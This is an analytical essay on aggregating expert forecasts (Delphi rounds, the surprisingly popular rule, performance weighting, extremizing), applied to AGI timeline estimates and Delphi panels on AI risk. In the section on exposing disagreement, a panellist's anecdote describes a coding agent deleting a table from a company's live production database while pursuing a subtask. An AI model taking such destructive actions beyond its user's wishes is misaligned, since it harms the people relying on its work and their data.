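Dalkey found no sign that sharing reasons made answers more accurate. He asked students in one group to give their reasons if their second answer lay outside the middle half of the first-round answers, then summarised the reasons and circulated them before the third round. A control group got only the median and quartiles. The group that read the reasons was no more accurate than the control group and improved no more. In an earlier experiment that also circulated reasons, answers were most accurate in the second round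 and got worse after that.

Rowe and Wright got the opposite result in 1996. They compared three groups: one that simply forecast again, one that saw means and medians, and one that read other people's reasons without any averages. Accuracy improved most in the group that read reasons. Its members changed their forecasts less often than the others, but their changes tended to be towards the right answer. The other two groups made larger changes, which did not tend to improve their accuracy.

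The two results can be reconciled by considering what the participants knew. Dalkey's students were explaining guesses about quantities that none of them knew, so their reasons contained little information. He noted that he had fed back only more opinions, not hard information, and that adding more opinions might well soon stop helping. People forecasting political and economic events may each have read something that the others haven't. An informed minority has such information by definition, so the 1996 experiment matches its situation more closely.

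But Rowe and Wright recommend sending panellists the mean or median together with everyone's reasons, even though the most successful group in their experiment saw no averages. A panellist who gets both may read the arguments carefully or may simply move toward the median. In Best's 1974 study, panels that got reasons as well as averages made more accurate judgments than panels that got averages alone, which offers some support for the combination. However, when Boje and Murnighan supplied some written arguments in 1982, their panels became less accurate on three of four items. Rowe and Wright blame the task and the choice of panellists, which is plausible, but they could explain any failure that way.

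Panellists who discuss their reasons aloud aren't reliably more accurate than those who write them down. In the nominal group technique, panellists discuss the answers between rounds but still make their final estimates alone. Rowe and Wright cite two studies in which these groups were more accurate than Delphi groups, three that found no notable difference, and one in which the Delphi groups were more accurate. Rowe and Wright suspect that discussion gives too much weight to the most eloquent members.

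### A majority against every participant

In a real panel, the majority is often right, which makes it hard to tell whether people who join it have been persuaded or have merely given way. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, avoided this problem by putting every participant in the minority. They first collected yes-or-no answers to ten short-term forecasting questions, with reasons, from 30 people. Then they recruited another 252 people online and asked them the same questions, one at a time. After each answer, participants saw 6 to 18 of the collected answers with their reasons. Two-thirds of these answers always disagreed with the participant's own.

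Simulating the panels also made the experiment practical. The researchers calculated that they would need 840 people to compare real Delphi panels of just two sizes, five and nine members.

Participants changed at most just over one answer in ten, even though all of them had been told that most people disagreed with them. Their changes made answers worse about as often as better, so overall accuracy didn't improve. Participants who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, but neither initial confidence nor the variety of the reasons they read made a significant difference on its own.

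This result hints that knowledge does protect people from the majority, although it looks like a failure of the method. On eight of the ten questions, most participants were right at the start, so there were more right answers to abandon than wrong ones to correct. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right and five change in each direction. The total number of right answers stays at 70, but people have abandoned 7% of the right answers and corrected 17% of the wrong ones, so those who were wrong were more than twice as likely to change. Bolger and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and with so few changes the evidence is only suggestive.

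The result is hard to reconcile with Sackman's charge that panellists give in to the group. It fits better with research on advice, cited by Bolger and colleagues, which finds that people tend to give others' opinions too little weight compared with their own. Participants forecasting AI risk in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also barely converged after months of argument. Because people hold on to their own views, an informed minority is unlikely to give in to a set of anonymous answers, but it is just as unlikely to win over the majority.

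Two features of the experiment may have made people unusually stubborn. The question was yes-or-no, so participants couldn't shift partway, as Dalkey's students could with their estimates. Also, a third of the answers each participant saw agreed with her own and gave reasons. A single dissenter who sees nine people against her might well behave differently. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude from the wider literature that changes of opinion are most likely to be appropriate in mixed groups that protect the minority opinion. The participants had that kind of protection, and it was enough to keep most of them from changing their answers.

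### Two experiments on crowds

Researchers outside the Delphi tradition have run similar experiments and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Swiss geography and crime five times in a row. Between rounds, some students saw nothing, some saw the group's mean, and some saw everyone's answers. The estimates of students who received either kind of feedback moved closer together, but the collective estimate became no more accurate. These students also grew more confident without good reason.

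*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, 2017) reports an online experiment with 1,360 people in groups of 40. In some groups, everyone was connected to the same number of others and saw the average of their answers. The mean answer in these groups became more accurate because people with better first answers revised them less. In other groups, everyone could see one central person. These groups moved towards that person's answer, which helped when it pulled them towards the truth and hurt when it pulled them away.

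The absence of a dominant member can't be the whole explanation, since Lorenz's students didn't have one either. They all saw the same mean or the same full set of answers. Not having a dominant member keeps any one person's answer from getting extra weight, but this removes only one source of error in the mean. Whether the mean then improves depends on the condition in the opening example. In Becker's groups, people nearer the truth moved less, and the difference was large enough to shift the mean. In Lorenz's groups, the link between accuracy and stubbornness was either absent or too weak to detect. With twelve sessions of twelve students, a modest gain would have been easy to miss, and Dalkey's results suggest that the gain is usually modest.

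A conventional Delphi looks more like the groups in which everyone had equal influence, because each answer counts once towards the median. But an organiser can accidentally make one panellist central. If ten panellists all read the same well-written rationale and little else, its author has roughly the influence of the person everyone could see in Becker's experiment. An informed minority can persuade the panel this way, but so can an eloquent panellist who is wrong.

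### Agreement without knowledge

Most Delphi studies have no true answer to check against, so their organisers measure agreement instead. In *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, Birko, Dove and Özdemir used a computer simulation to test what affects these measures. Each simulated expert began with a random score from 1 to 10 on every question. Over two more rounds, the experts moved towards the mean of the nearest cluster of opinion. The researchers varied how far they moved, from zero (nobody moves) to one (everyone moves the whole way).

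The simulated experts' first scores were random and reflected no knowledge, so any agreement beyond chance came from conformity. As conformity went from zero to one, the share of pairs of experts who gave the same score varied by 48 percentage points. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, varied by 0.50 on a scale that typically runs from 0 to 1. A high kappa may therefore reflect the panel's tendency to conform.

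The interquartile range depended much less on conformity, varying by about three-quarters of a point on the ten-point scale. But it was the measure most sensitive to the number of experts, varying by about 3.6 points as panels ranged from 6 to 50 members. If consensus is defined by a fixed rule, such as the middle half spanning no more than two points, one panel could therefore meet it while another that differs only in size does not. The number of questions made almost no difference to any of the nine measures.

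For the simulation, Birko and colleagues suggest counting a minority as a separate camp only if it has at least half as many experts as the largest cluster. Two dissenters facing a cluster of eight would not qualify, and the program would pull them towards the eight. This is a reasonable model of how isolated people behave, but it ignores the possibility that the two know something the others don't. Real experts don't start from random numbers, as the simulated ones did. Still, the results show that a panel can meet a consensus criterion without having any knowledge to pool.

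### Who drops out

Almost none of this evidence covers panellists who leave. Paid students in a laboratory usually stay until the end, whereas a busy expert can ignore the next questionnaire. In the panel of five, if both panellists who say 100 leave before anyone changes their mind, the mean falls from 76 to 60. If one of the other three leaves instead, it rises to 80. A reader who sees only the final mean can't tell whether panellists left or changed their minds.

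Rowe and Wright leave open who drops out. Dissenters may leave because they tire of defending themselves, but those with strong minority views may also be more likely to stay, because they care more about the result than panellists who agree with the median and see nothing left to add.

Organisers could easily find out whether dropout or persuasion moved the mean in their own panels, because they already have the first answers of everyone who left. They could compare these with the first answers of those who stayed, and recalculate the first-round mean using only the stayers. If both panellists who answered 100 leave, the stayers' first-round mean is 60, the same as the final mean, so the whole fall from 76 comes from dropout.

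## Statistical rules meant to find a minority that knows more

Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes. The capital is Harrisburg, and the minority who know this are outvoted, even if none of them drops out or gives in to the group. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed finding such a minority by also asking everyone what percentage of the other respondents will say yes.

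Suppose 65% of people say yes, and the average prediction is that 75% will. Then 35% have said no, which is more than the 25% predicted, so the rule correctly picks "no". Prelec and colleagues call this the "surprisingly popular" answer. In their data, people who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while people who said no expected to be outnumbered. When the same people judged whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is, neither group misjudged the other in this way, and the rule picked the majority's answer.

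The rule works because people can imagine being wrong. Suppose 85% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% say yes given that it isn't, so a majority vote picks "yes" either way. People who know both figures, but not which situation they are in, will predict something in between, such as 75%. The actual vote is at one end of that range, so the correct answer always gets more votes than predicted.

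More generally, let A be the share of people who choose the correct answer, and B the share who would have chosen that same answer if it had been wrong. Someone who gives the correct answer a probability of q predicts

predicted share = qA + (1 − q)B

A is larger than B, because people vote for the answer their evidence favours. The prediction is therefore below A unless q is 1.

The proof assumes a yes-or-no question, a very large number of respondents, and at least some people who vote for the wrong answer. It also assumes that everyone has the same background knowledge, receives private evidence independently of the others, and reasons perfectly about what others would see in each situation. With more than two possible answers, several can be more popular than predicted, and the method needs additional calculations. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) emphasises that respondents must also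 be honest. Someone campaigning for "no" could help it win by predicting that hardly anyone will choose it. Organisers can discourage this by rewarding accurate predictions.

Some of these assumptions can fail without much harm. If people predict the vote in whichever situation they think more likely, the rule still works. If they find the prediction too hard and guess 50%, the result moves closer to the majority's answer. Misleading evidence is a bigger problem, because the rule can only find the answer that best fits what the respondents know.

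Asking people how confident they are can't replace asking them to predict the vote. Prelec and colleagues constructed versions of the Philadelphia and Columbia questions in which two-thirds of people say yes with 67% confidence and one-third say no with 83% confidence. These figures are the same for both questions, but the correct answer is "no" for Philadelphia and "yes" for Columbia, so no formula that uses only these figures can get both right. A typical Delphi has the same limitation, because its organisers collect probabilities but don't ask panellists to predict each other's answers.

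Across 490 questions about capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions for which people also gave their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than votes weighted by confidence. It made 48% fewer errors than majority voting on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge.

These figures probably overstate how much the rule would help an ordinary panel. Every question about capitals named the state's most populous city, which can mislead a majority in the way the rule is designed to correct. For the general-knowledge test, the researchers chose questions so that the majority had been wrong on about half of them in pilot tests.

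The art prices are a better model of expert forecasting. When a work was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. The rule reduced the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%. Experts on a forecasting panel may also start from the same base rate, while only a few have a specific reason to depart from it.

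### Forecasts instead of facts

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tested the rule on predictions of future events. The table shows how many outcomes each method predicted correctly, with each tie counted as half.

| Events | Forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games | All students | 116.5 | 111 |
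| The same games | Top fifth on a football quiz | 127.5 | 130 |
| 110 US election races | All online participants | 87 | 88 |
| The same races | Best scorers on a politics quiz | 87.5 | 91 |
| The same races | Self-described experts | 85 | 79 |
| 465 basketball games | Mainly members of basketball and betting forums | 306.5 | 313 |

The rule helped people who had shown they knew the subject, but the gains were tiny. Statistical forecasts from FiveThirtyEight beat the rule in all three studies. In an earlier test on football by Lee and colleagues, which Rutchick and colleagues summarise, majority voting did better than the rule even among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable.

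One would expect a smaller gain when nobody knows the answer. Some respondents know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but even the best-informed football fan has only a slightly better idea than other fans of who will win on Sunday. Forecasting the distant future is probably more like predicting football games.

The rule is also risky in a small panel. Suppose the organisers ask the earlier panel of ten, with eight experts at 5% and two at 60%, whether the event is more likely than not, and only the two say yes. If the eight expect 5% of the panel to say yes and the two expect 20%, the average prediction is 8%, so the rule picks "yes" on two votes out of ten. It would also pick "yes" if the two had misread the question, because nobody would have predicted the mistake. The organisers would also have to ask for predictions before sending any feedback. Once panellists have seen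 how the first round split, they can use it to predict the next vote, and a dissenting answer is no longer surprisingly popular.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed another approach, the *classical model*, which tests the experts and gives more weight to those who do well. For each question, experts give a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Some questions are about the future, and others are test questions whose answers the organisers can look up.

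The test measures *calibration*, or whether the expert's probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true answers fall below the low value, 45% between the low value and the median, 45% between the median and the high value, and 5% above the high value. With n test questions, the model compares these expected shares pᵢ with the actual shares sᵢ:

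D = 2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. Suppose an expert answers 16 test questions. The true values that miss the expert's ranges fall equally often above and below them, and the rest split evenly around the expert's medians. Four misses then give a score of 0.40, six give 0.04, and eight give 0.001.

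An expert could avoid misses by always giving very wide ranges, so the model also measures *informativeness*, which is higher when the ranges are narrow. It multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and sets the weight to zero if calibration is below a cut-off. In practice, calibration affects the weight far more because it varies much more between experts.

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) used this method with 22 ice-sheet specialists at two workshops for *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. One question, reproduced in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, was how many millimetres ice discharge from Greenland would add to sea level by 2100 if the world warmed by 5 °C. The specialists discussed the questions together but answered them privately. The next day they saw preliminary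 results and could revise their answers, but Bamber and colleagues report that few did.

Eight of the 22 specialists passed the calibration cut-off of 0.01, and the other 14 got no weight. Two of the eight together had 58% of the weight. The table shows how much sea-level rise these eight expected from the ice sheets with 5 °C of warming, first with equal weights and then with weights based on the test. The figures come from Bamber and colleagues' supplement and leave out a small steady rise that the main paper adds.

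| By the year | Median, equal weights | Median, test-based weights | 95th percentile, equal weights | 95th percentile, test-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 46 cm | 43 cm | 179 cm | 170 cm |
| 2200 | 129 cm | 115 cm | 844 cm | 735 cm |
| 2300 | 214 cm | 202 cm | 1,070 cm | 966 cm |

For 2200, the switch lowers the 95th percentile by more than a metre but the median by only 14 cm. The choice of cut-off can matter even more. For the American specialists alone, choosing the cut-off that gave the best combined test score lowered the 95th percentile for 2200 from 769 to 505 cm, while the median rose from 112 to 118 cm. The drop in the 95th percentile would matter to someone planning a sea wall, but the median does not show it.

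Performance weighting can increase a minority's influence or remove it entirely. In the panel of ten, the plain mean is 16%. If the two experts at 60% did as well on the test questions as the top two ice-sheet specialists and together got 58% of the weight, the weighted mean would be 37%. If both failed the cut-off, it would be 5%. An expert's weight doesn't depend on how many others agree with her, which is an advantage over Delphi feedback. But a few test answers can change that weight substantially. In the example with 16 test questions, going from four misses to six cuts an expert's calibration score by a factor of eleven.

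An expert can be well calibrated without knowing much about the subject, or know a great deal and be overconfident. Bamber and colleagues say that the method is particularly good at finding people who can quantify their uncertainty, rather than people with narrow specialist knowledge or a high reputation. Yet a narrow specialist may be the informed minority that an organiser is looking for. The paper also reports how the 22 specialists divided on the causes of recent ice loss, so readers can see the disagreement whatever weight the method gives each person. For West Antarctica, seven mainly blamed natural variability, seven put more weight on external causes such as warming, and eight weighted the two equally.

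Good test questions may not exist for distant events. An ice-sheet specialist can be tested on measurements from her own field, but nobody can check whether doing well on them predicts skill at forecasting the year 2300. Researchers have checked performance weighting by setting weights with some of the test questions and scoring the result on the rest. Bamber and colleagues report that it does better than equal weighting in such checks. This is good evidence for questions that resemble the test questions, but weak evidence for events that don't.

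The problem is worse for AI because experts who are good at predicting next year's test scores for AI systems, which organisers could ask about, may have no special insight into when AI will be able to do most jobs. If experts' 90% ranges miss half the answers on familiar questions, organisers can reasonably widen those experts' ranges on harder ones, but they still can't tell whether the experts expect advanced AI too early or too late.

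### Extremizing

*Extremizing* moves an averaged probability further from 50%:

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

The formula raises the odds to the power a. If a is 1, nothing changes, and larger values push the probability closer to 0% or 100%. With a = 2, a probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25, becomes odds of 0.0625, which is about 6%, and a probability of 70% becomes 84%.

The usual justification is that forecasters hold different evidence. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) retells an example from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which ten advisers each tell the US president that a raid has a 70% chance of success. If they have all read the same file, the president should also put the chance at 70%. If they have different evidence, such as satellite pictures, decoded messages and an informant, he should be much more confident than any of them.

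Suppose two advisers each start at 50%, see independent evidence, and then say 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Together they multiply the odds by 5.44, which gives 84%, the same as the formula with a = 2. For ten advisers with completely independent evidence, a would be 10 and the result would be 99.98%. Real advisers share much of their information, so the right value of a is usually far lower.

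Tetlock's Good Judgment Project tested extremizing in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that large amounts of extremizing improved accuracy, and that a good algorithm might lower a diverse group's forecast of 30% to 15% or 10%. Those changes correspond to *a* values of about 2.0 and 2.6. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a review of this research, reports that the best polls combined with the best algorithms were often at least as accurate as prediction markets.

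It is harder to say how much of this success came from extremizing, since Tetlock's algorithms also gave more weight to better forecasters. Other adjustments can matter a lot. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, a plain average of everyone's forecasts had an error score of 0.331, where lower is better. The full algorithm reduced the error to 0.245, and averaging only the most recent 30% of forecasts achieved nearly two-thirds of that improvement, reducing it to 0.276.

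The tournament also had many questions that resolved quickly, which let researchers check whether a given amount of extremizing helped. A panel forecasting a single event decades away can't run that check. A Delphi panel has even less reason to extremize after panellists have read each other's reasons, because their final answers already reflect much of the evidence that the formula is supposed to combine.

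Extremizing is a mistake when forecasters have the same evidence but rival models. In the panel of ten, suppose the eight at 5% think a trend will stall and the two at 60% think it will continue. The mean is 16%, and extremizing it with a = 2 gives 3.5%. This more than cancels the dissenters' effect on the mean and produces a forecast lower than anyone's, which no panellist's evidence justifies.

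### Ten essays that all say 20%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used extremizing to argue for lower forecasts of advanced AI in a paper for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The funder defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as, roughly, AI that people can train quickly and cheaply to do almost any economically or strategically valuable task for about the cost of a human or less. The judges' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders arrived at 0.4% by multiplying the probabilities of ten necessary steps, such as a 16% chance that running AGI becomes cheap enough.

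In an appendix, they argue that readers should expect to become more confident after reading the paper, whatever it contains. They imagine someone who gives an event a 20% chance and then consults an infallible oracle. She has an 80% chance of ending at 0% and a 20% chance of ending at 100%. They are right, but the average of those outcomes is still 20%, as they acknowledge. The prospect of learning more therefore gives her no reason to lower her estimate in advance.

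They then imagine that the judges receive ten essays that all put the probability at about 20%. They argue that the judges should go below 20%, perhaps to 10% or 7%, because the essays would draw on different sources and perspectives. They apply Tetlock's ratios to the probability itself, so a cut from 30% to 15% becomes a cut from 20% to 10%. Putting the corresponding values of a into the formula would have produced larger cuts, to about 6% or 3%.

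The argument works only if the essays contain different evidence, not just different perspectives. People who write about AI timelines mostly have access to the same published facts about computing costs, test results and the brain. They disagree about what those facts imply, for instance whether AI needs as much computing power as a brain. The judges' estimates may well reflect the same kind of disagreement. If two judges estimate 10% and 45%, their mean is 27.5%, and setting a = 2 lowers it to 12.6%. That is close to the lower estimate, with no reason given for rejecting the higher one.

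Even if each essay used completely different evidence, the direction of the adjustment would depend on what people would have estimated before seeing that evidence. The formula moves estimates away from 50%, which makes sense if they would have started at 50%. If they would have started at 20%, ten essays with estimates of 20% contain no net evidence, and the combined estimate should stay at 20%. If they would have started at 10%, each of those essays is evidence for early AGI. Two independent essays would then raise the odds from 0.11 to 0.25 after the first and 0.56 after the second, which is a probability of 36%.

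This is awkward for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, because their next appendix argues against treating 50% as the neutral starting point. They list 20 futures without transformative AGI by 2043 and two with it, which would suggest starting at 2/22, or 9%. They offer this only as an illustration and admit that a different list could give 91%. But a reader who accepted 9% and believed the essays contained independent evidence would have to move up from 20%, whereas they recommend moving down.

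None of this refutes the 0.4% estimate, which depends on the ten steps, not on the appendix. But it means that a judge whose estimate is 20% would need a reason from those steps, such as the cost of computing, before lowering it towards 0.4%.

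## Two Delphi panels on AI

In the spring of 2024, a panel of 29 experts on European AI policy answered a two-round Delphi designed to bring out disagreement. In the autumn of 2025, a panel of 272 specialists in the risks of AI took part in a three-round Delphi that ranked those risks. Both sets of organisers collected written reasons as well as ratings and gave every expert equal weight.

### 24 risks and five levels of harm

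*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on the larger panel. Experts from 37 countries assessed 24 categories of risk, including fraud, environmental damage and misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human goals. For each category, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The organisers then averaged the experts' distributions, so the result is a linear pool.

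"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm that is harder to measure, such as a global collapse of democracy. Assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were, the mean estimated probability of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 categories. Assuming they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, it stayed above 10% for five categories and was at least 5% for all 24.

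Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of each other's ratings and could read the anonymous comments in full, below a summary. In the supplement's example, an AI system wrote the summary. Gordon and Helmer's panellists in 1964 received only a sentence or so on the minority's reasons.

The organisers pre-filled the experts' earlier answers to save them time. A panellist who did nothing therefore kept her earlier answer, so a dissenter wouldn't drift towards the group out of fatigue. But an unchanged answer doesn't show whether she considered the counterarguments or skipped them. Of the 272 panellists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Saeri and colleagues don't report whether the 58 who left had answered differently from those who stayed.

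The experts also rated, on five-point scales, who is most vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it. The organisers counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than a set share were exactly on it. That share is 60% in the paper but 50% in the supplement. Among vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, the top of the scale, 81% met the criterion, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most at the extremes.

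Part of that result comes from the scale. The median can be 5 only if at least half the raters choose 5, which almost satisfies the second condition, whereas a median of 3 doesn't require half of them to choose 3. But the first condition is harder to meet when the median is 5, because only ratings of 4 and 5 lie within one point of it, so some of the difference is probably real. The organisers didn't apply the criterion to the probabilities of harm because they thought it didn't suit distributions, so readers can't use it to judge whether the panel agreed about catastrophe.

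### What the means hide

A panel's mean forecast is 20% if everyone says 20%, but also if a fifth say 80% and the rest say 5%, in which case nobody on the panel believes the published figure. Readers need to know the spread of the answers to tell these cases apart.

Saeri and colleagues write that experts "diverge sharply" over the chance of catastrophe and that disagreement about severity was greatest in the tails. But they don't report the size of these differences in their text or tables. For the probability of catastrophe, they give means and 95% confidence intervals but no medians, quartiles or standard deviations.

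The intervals do allow a rough estimate. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, and the standard error is the standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from their mean) divided by the square root of the number of raters:

standard deviation ≈ √n × width of the interval / 3.92

The table applies this formula to the five risks with the highest mean severity, using the number of experts who claimed knowledge of each.

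| Risk | Experts | Mean chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 27 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 29 points |
| Centralisation of power | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 29 points |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 20 points |
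| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 20 points |

A mean forecast of 20% has a standard deviation of zero if every expert says 20%, and of 30 points if a fifth say 80% and the rest say 5%. The first three risks in the table come close to the second case. If only 79% of the experts listed for each risk rated its severity, the implied standard deviations would be about a ninth lower, but all five would still exceed their means.

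A standard deviation doesn't show how the answers were distributed, so these experts didn't necessarily split into two camps. But because no answer can be below zero, a standard deviation larger than the mean requires some answers far above it. Most of the experts probably answered below the mean. If so, fewer than 18 risks might have passed 10% had the organisers published medians.

Some of the spread may come from how experts read the definition of catastrophe. One wrote that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even in a flourishing economy. In comments on scams and cyberattacks, experts spread the $100 billion threshold over five years and argued that losses already exceed the resulting $20 billion a year. An expert who adds up losses this way should put the probability of catastrophe close to 100%, while one who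 expects the same losses but imagines a single disaster might put it at 2%. The published scale doesn't specify which reading is correct, and the comments suggest that the later rounds hadn't cleared this up.

The text and tables also don't show how far the experts moved between rounds. In the comments, one expert described raising the vulnerability of schools and universities to interacting AI systems from "minimally" to "highly" after reading what others had written. Another still rated regulators as minimally responsible for dealing with AI fraud, arguing that nobody holds judges responsible for crimes. These comments don't show how many experts moved or in which direction. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so if the files include each round's answers, anyone can compare the spread of answers in the first round with the spread in the last.

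News coverage made the panel sound more united than it was. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reported that a panel of 272 experts had found a very real risk of an international catastrophe. But experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so no risk had more than 163 raters. Environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with precautions, had 34. MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, announced the study under a heading that put catastrophic AI risks far above standard thresholds for tolerable risk. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues caution that their means summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

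### Sceptics who never joined

Recruitment can also exclude disagreement before the first questionnaire. Saeri and colleagues recruited through a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals; nominations by panellists; a public self-nomination form; and professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two sources, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. If all 163 are among the 272 panellists, the other 109 (40%) nominated themselves or came through the networks.

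The entry rules made it unlikely that many people who dismiss AI risk would take part. The study defined experts as people who knew about, worked on or researched harms from AI, and 99% of the panel had at least two years' professional experience in the area. People rarely make a career of studying a danger they think is imaginary. The panellists then chose which risks they knew enough about to rate, which probably filtered out more sceptics, since a researcher who thinks misalignment is a confused idea has little reason to claim expertise in it.

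Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be most worried about their own subject. They chose specialists because they thought generalist forecasters would lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart, which is reasonable but doesn't remove the bias. They also say that their results are within an order of magnitude of those from forecasting platforms. This is weak support, since estimates of 2% and 20% would count as agreeing.

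The panel may also lack people who know of dangers the other panellists haven't seen. Only 4% of the panellists who gave their type of employer worked at a frontier AI company (one that builds the most advanced systems). Staff at these companies may have seen test results that outsiders haven't, so they could form an informed minority that is either more or less worried than the rest of the panel.

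If each missing sceptic had put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, it would have taken 154 of them, added to the 120 experts in the table, to bring the mean for dangerous capabilities below 10%. For false information, adding 23 sceptics to 71 experts would have been enough. The highest means would therefore stay above 10% even with a fair amount of bias in recruitment, but the count of 18 risks out of 24 might fall.

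A few sceptics did take part. One panellist thought the risk concerning the welfare of AI systems was more than 99.999% likely to be "nothing". The panel's mean probability of catastrophe from this risk was still at least 5%, even with precautions. With 48 raters, one person moving from 5% to zero lowers the mean by only a tenth of a percentage point. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main figures because the experts had understood the question in different ways.

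### Exposing a disagreement without resolving it

Saeri and colleagues write that the remaining disagreements are ones "the Delphi method exposes rather than resolves". The method does seem to have exposed disagreements to the panellists. The summary on misalignment included the objection that AI has no goals of its own and only reflects human values. Another panellist quoted the objection and answered it with a story about a coding agent that had deleted a table from a company's live database while carrying out its task. The panellist argued that the agent didn't need a mind to pursue a subtask that conflicted with what its user wanted. Gordon and Helmer had regretted not giving their panel a chance to criticise the minority's reasons in this way.

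Readers see less of the disagreement than the panellists did. The supplement contains three to five comments on each risk, and the first of the four criteria for choosing them was that a comment should reflect a pattern across multiple experts. An argument that only one expert made doesn't meet that criterion, however good it is. The comments also have no identifying numbers, so a reader usually can't tell what probability went with an argument, or whether one person wrote several of the comments.

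The study did report one result in a way that shows disagreement. All the experts, whatever their speciality, could name the three risks that concerned them most, and Saeri and colleagues counted the answers. Even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists.

It is harder to judge whether the method failed to resolve disagreements, because that depends on how much the experts changed their answers. The three rounds may have settled many misunderstandings or hardly any. Saeri and colleagues argue that better evidence could settle disputes about who is vulnerable, but that disputes about who is responsible depend largely on values. For disputes that the Delphi left open, they suggest adversarial collaboration, in which opponents investigate their disagreement together.

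### Turoff's Policy Delphi

If experts disagree because they want different things, the average of their answers may describe a policy that none of them supports. Murray Turoff designed the Policy Delphi in 1970 for such disagreements. Its organiser looks for the strongest opposing positions and the reasons behind them. Panellists propose options, rate how desirable and feasible each one is, explain where they disagree, assess each other's reasons and then reconsider. The process gives a decision-maker competing cases to choose between.

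Later researchers developed ways to report several groups of answers instead of one central estimate. In the early 2000s, the Finnish futures researcher Petri Tapio used cluster analysis to sort panellists' answers into groups and turned each group into a separate scenario. A common form of cluster analysis starts with each answer in its own group and repeatedly merges the two nearest groups. Suppose six experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, 4%, 5%, 8%, 50% and 60%. The last merge would combine two groups separated by the gap between 8% and 50%, so an analyst would stop before it and report four experts between 2% and 8% and two between 50% and 60%. The mean of the six answers is 21.5%, the same as the larger panel's figure for dangerous capabilities.

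Clusters can mislead too. If six experts said 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% and 55%, the panel would have no camps, but the same procedure would still produce groups wherever the analyst chose to stop. An analyst can also treat a lone dissenter as noise. Publishing every answer beside the clusters helps, and it takes little space for a small panel.

### 29 experts on European AI policy

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a Policy Delphi to ask how European rules on AI could keep up with the technology. They invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, EU institutions and industry. Of these, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both. Both industry respondents in the first round dropped out, and only one other joined for the second. In that round, 80% of the panel rejected continued reliance on self-regulation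 by industry, but the panel included hardly anyone who might have defended it. Ojanen and colleagues warn that the make-up of the panel may have favoured formal regulation.

The researchers tested their questions at an expert meeting in Brussels, then used the first round to look for the issues that most divided the panel. They read the ratings and comments together and wrote a second questionnaire about more concrete policies. They give no numerical rule for choosing which disputes to pursue.

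One dispute concerned the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. In the first round, 34% of the experts thought it likely that this approach would remain suitable as AI advanced, 24% thought it unlikely, and 43% were neutral. The second questionnaire replaced this question with one about what would help keep the rules up to date, and 84% said it was important to have enough money and staff for enforcement. The experts may well agree about enforcement, but their answers don't settle whether the Act's approach will remain suitable.

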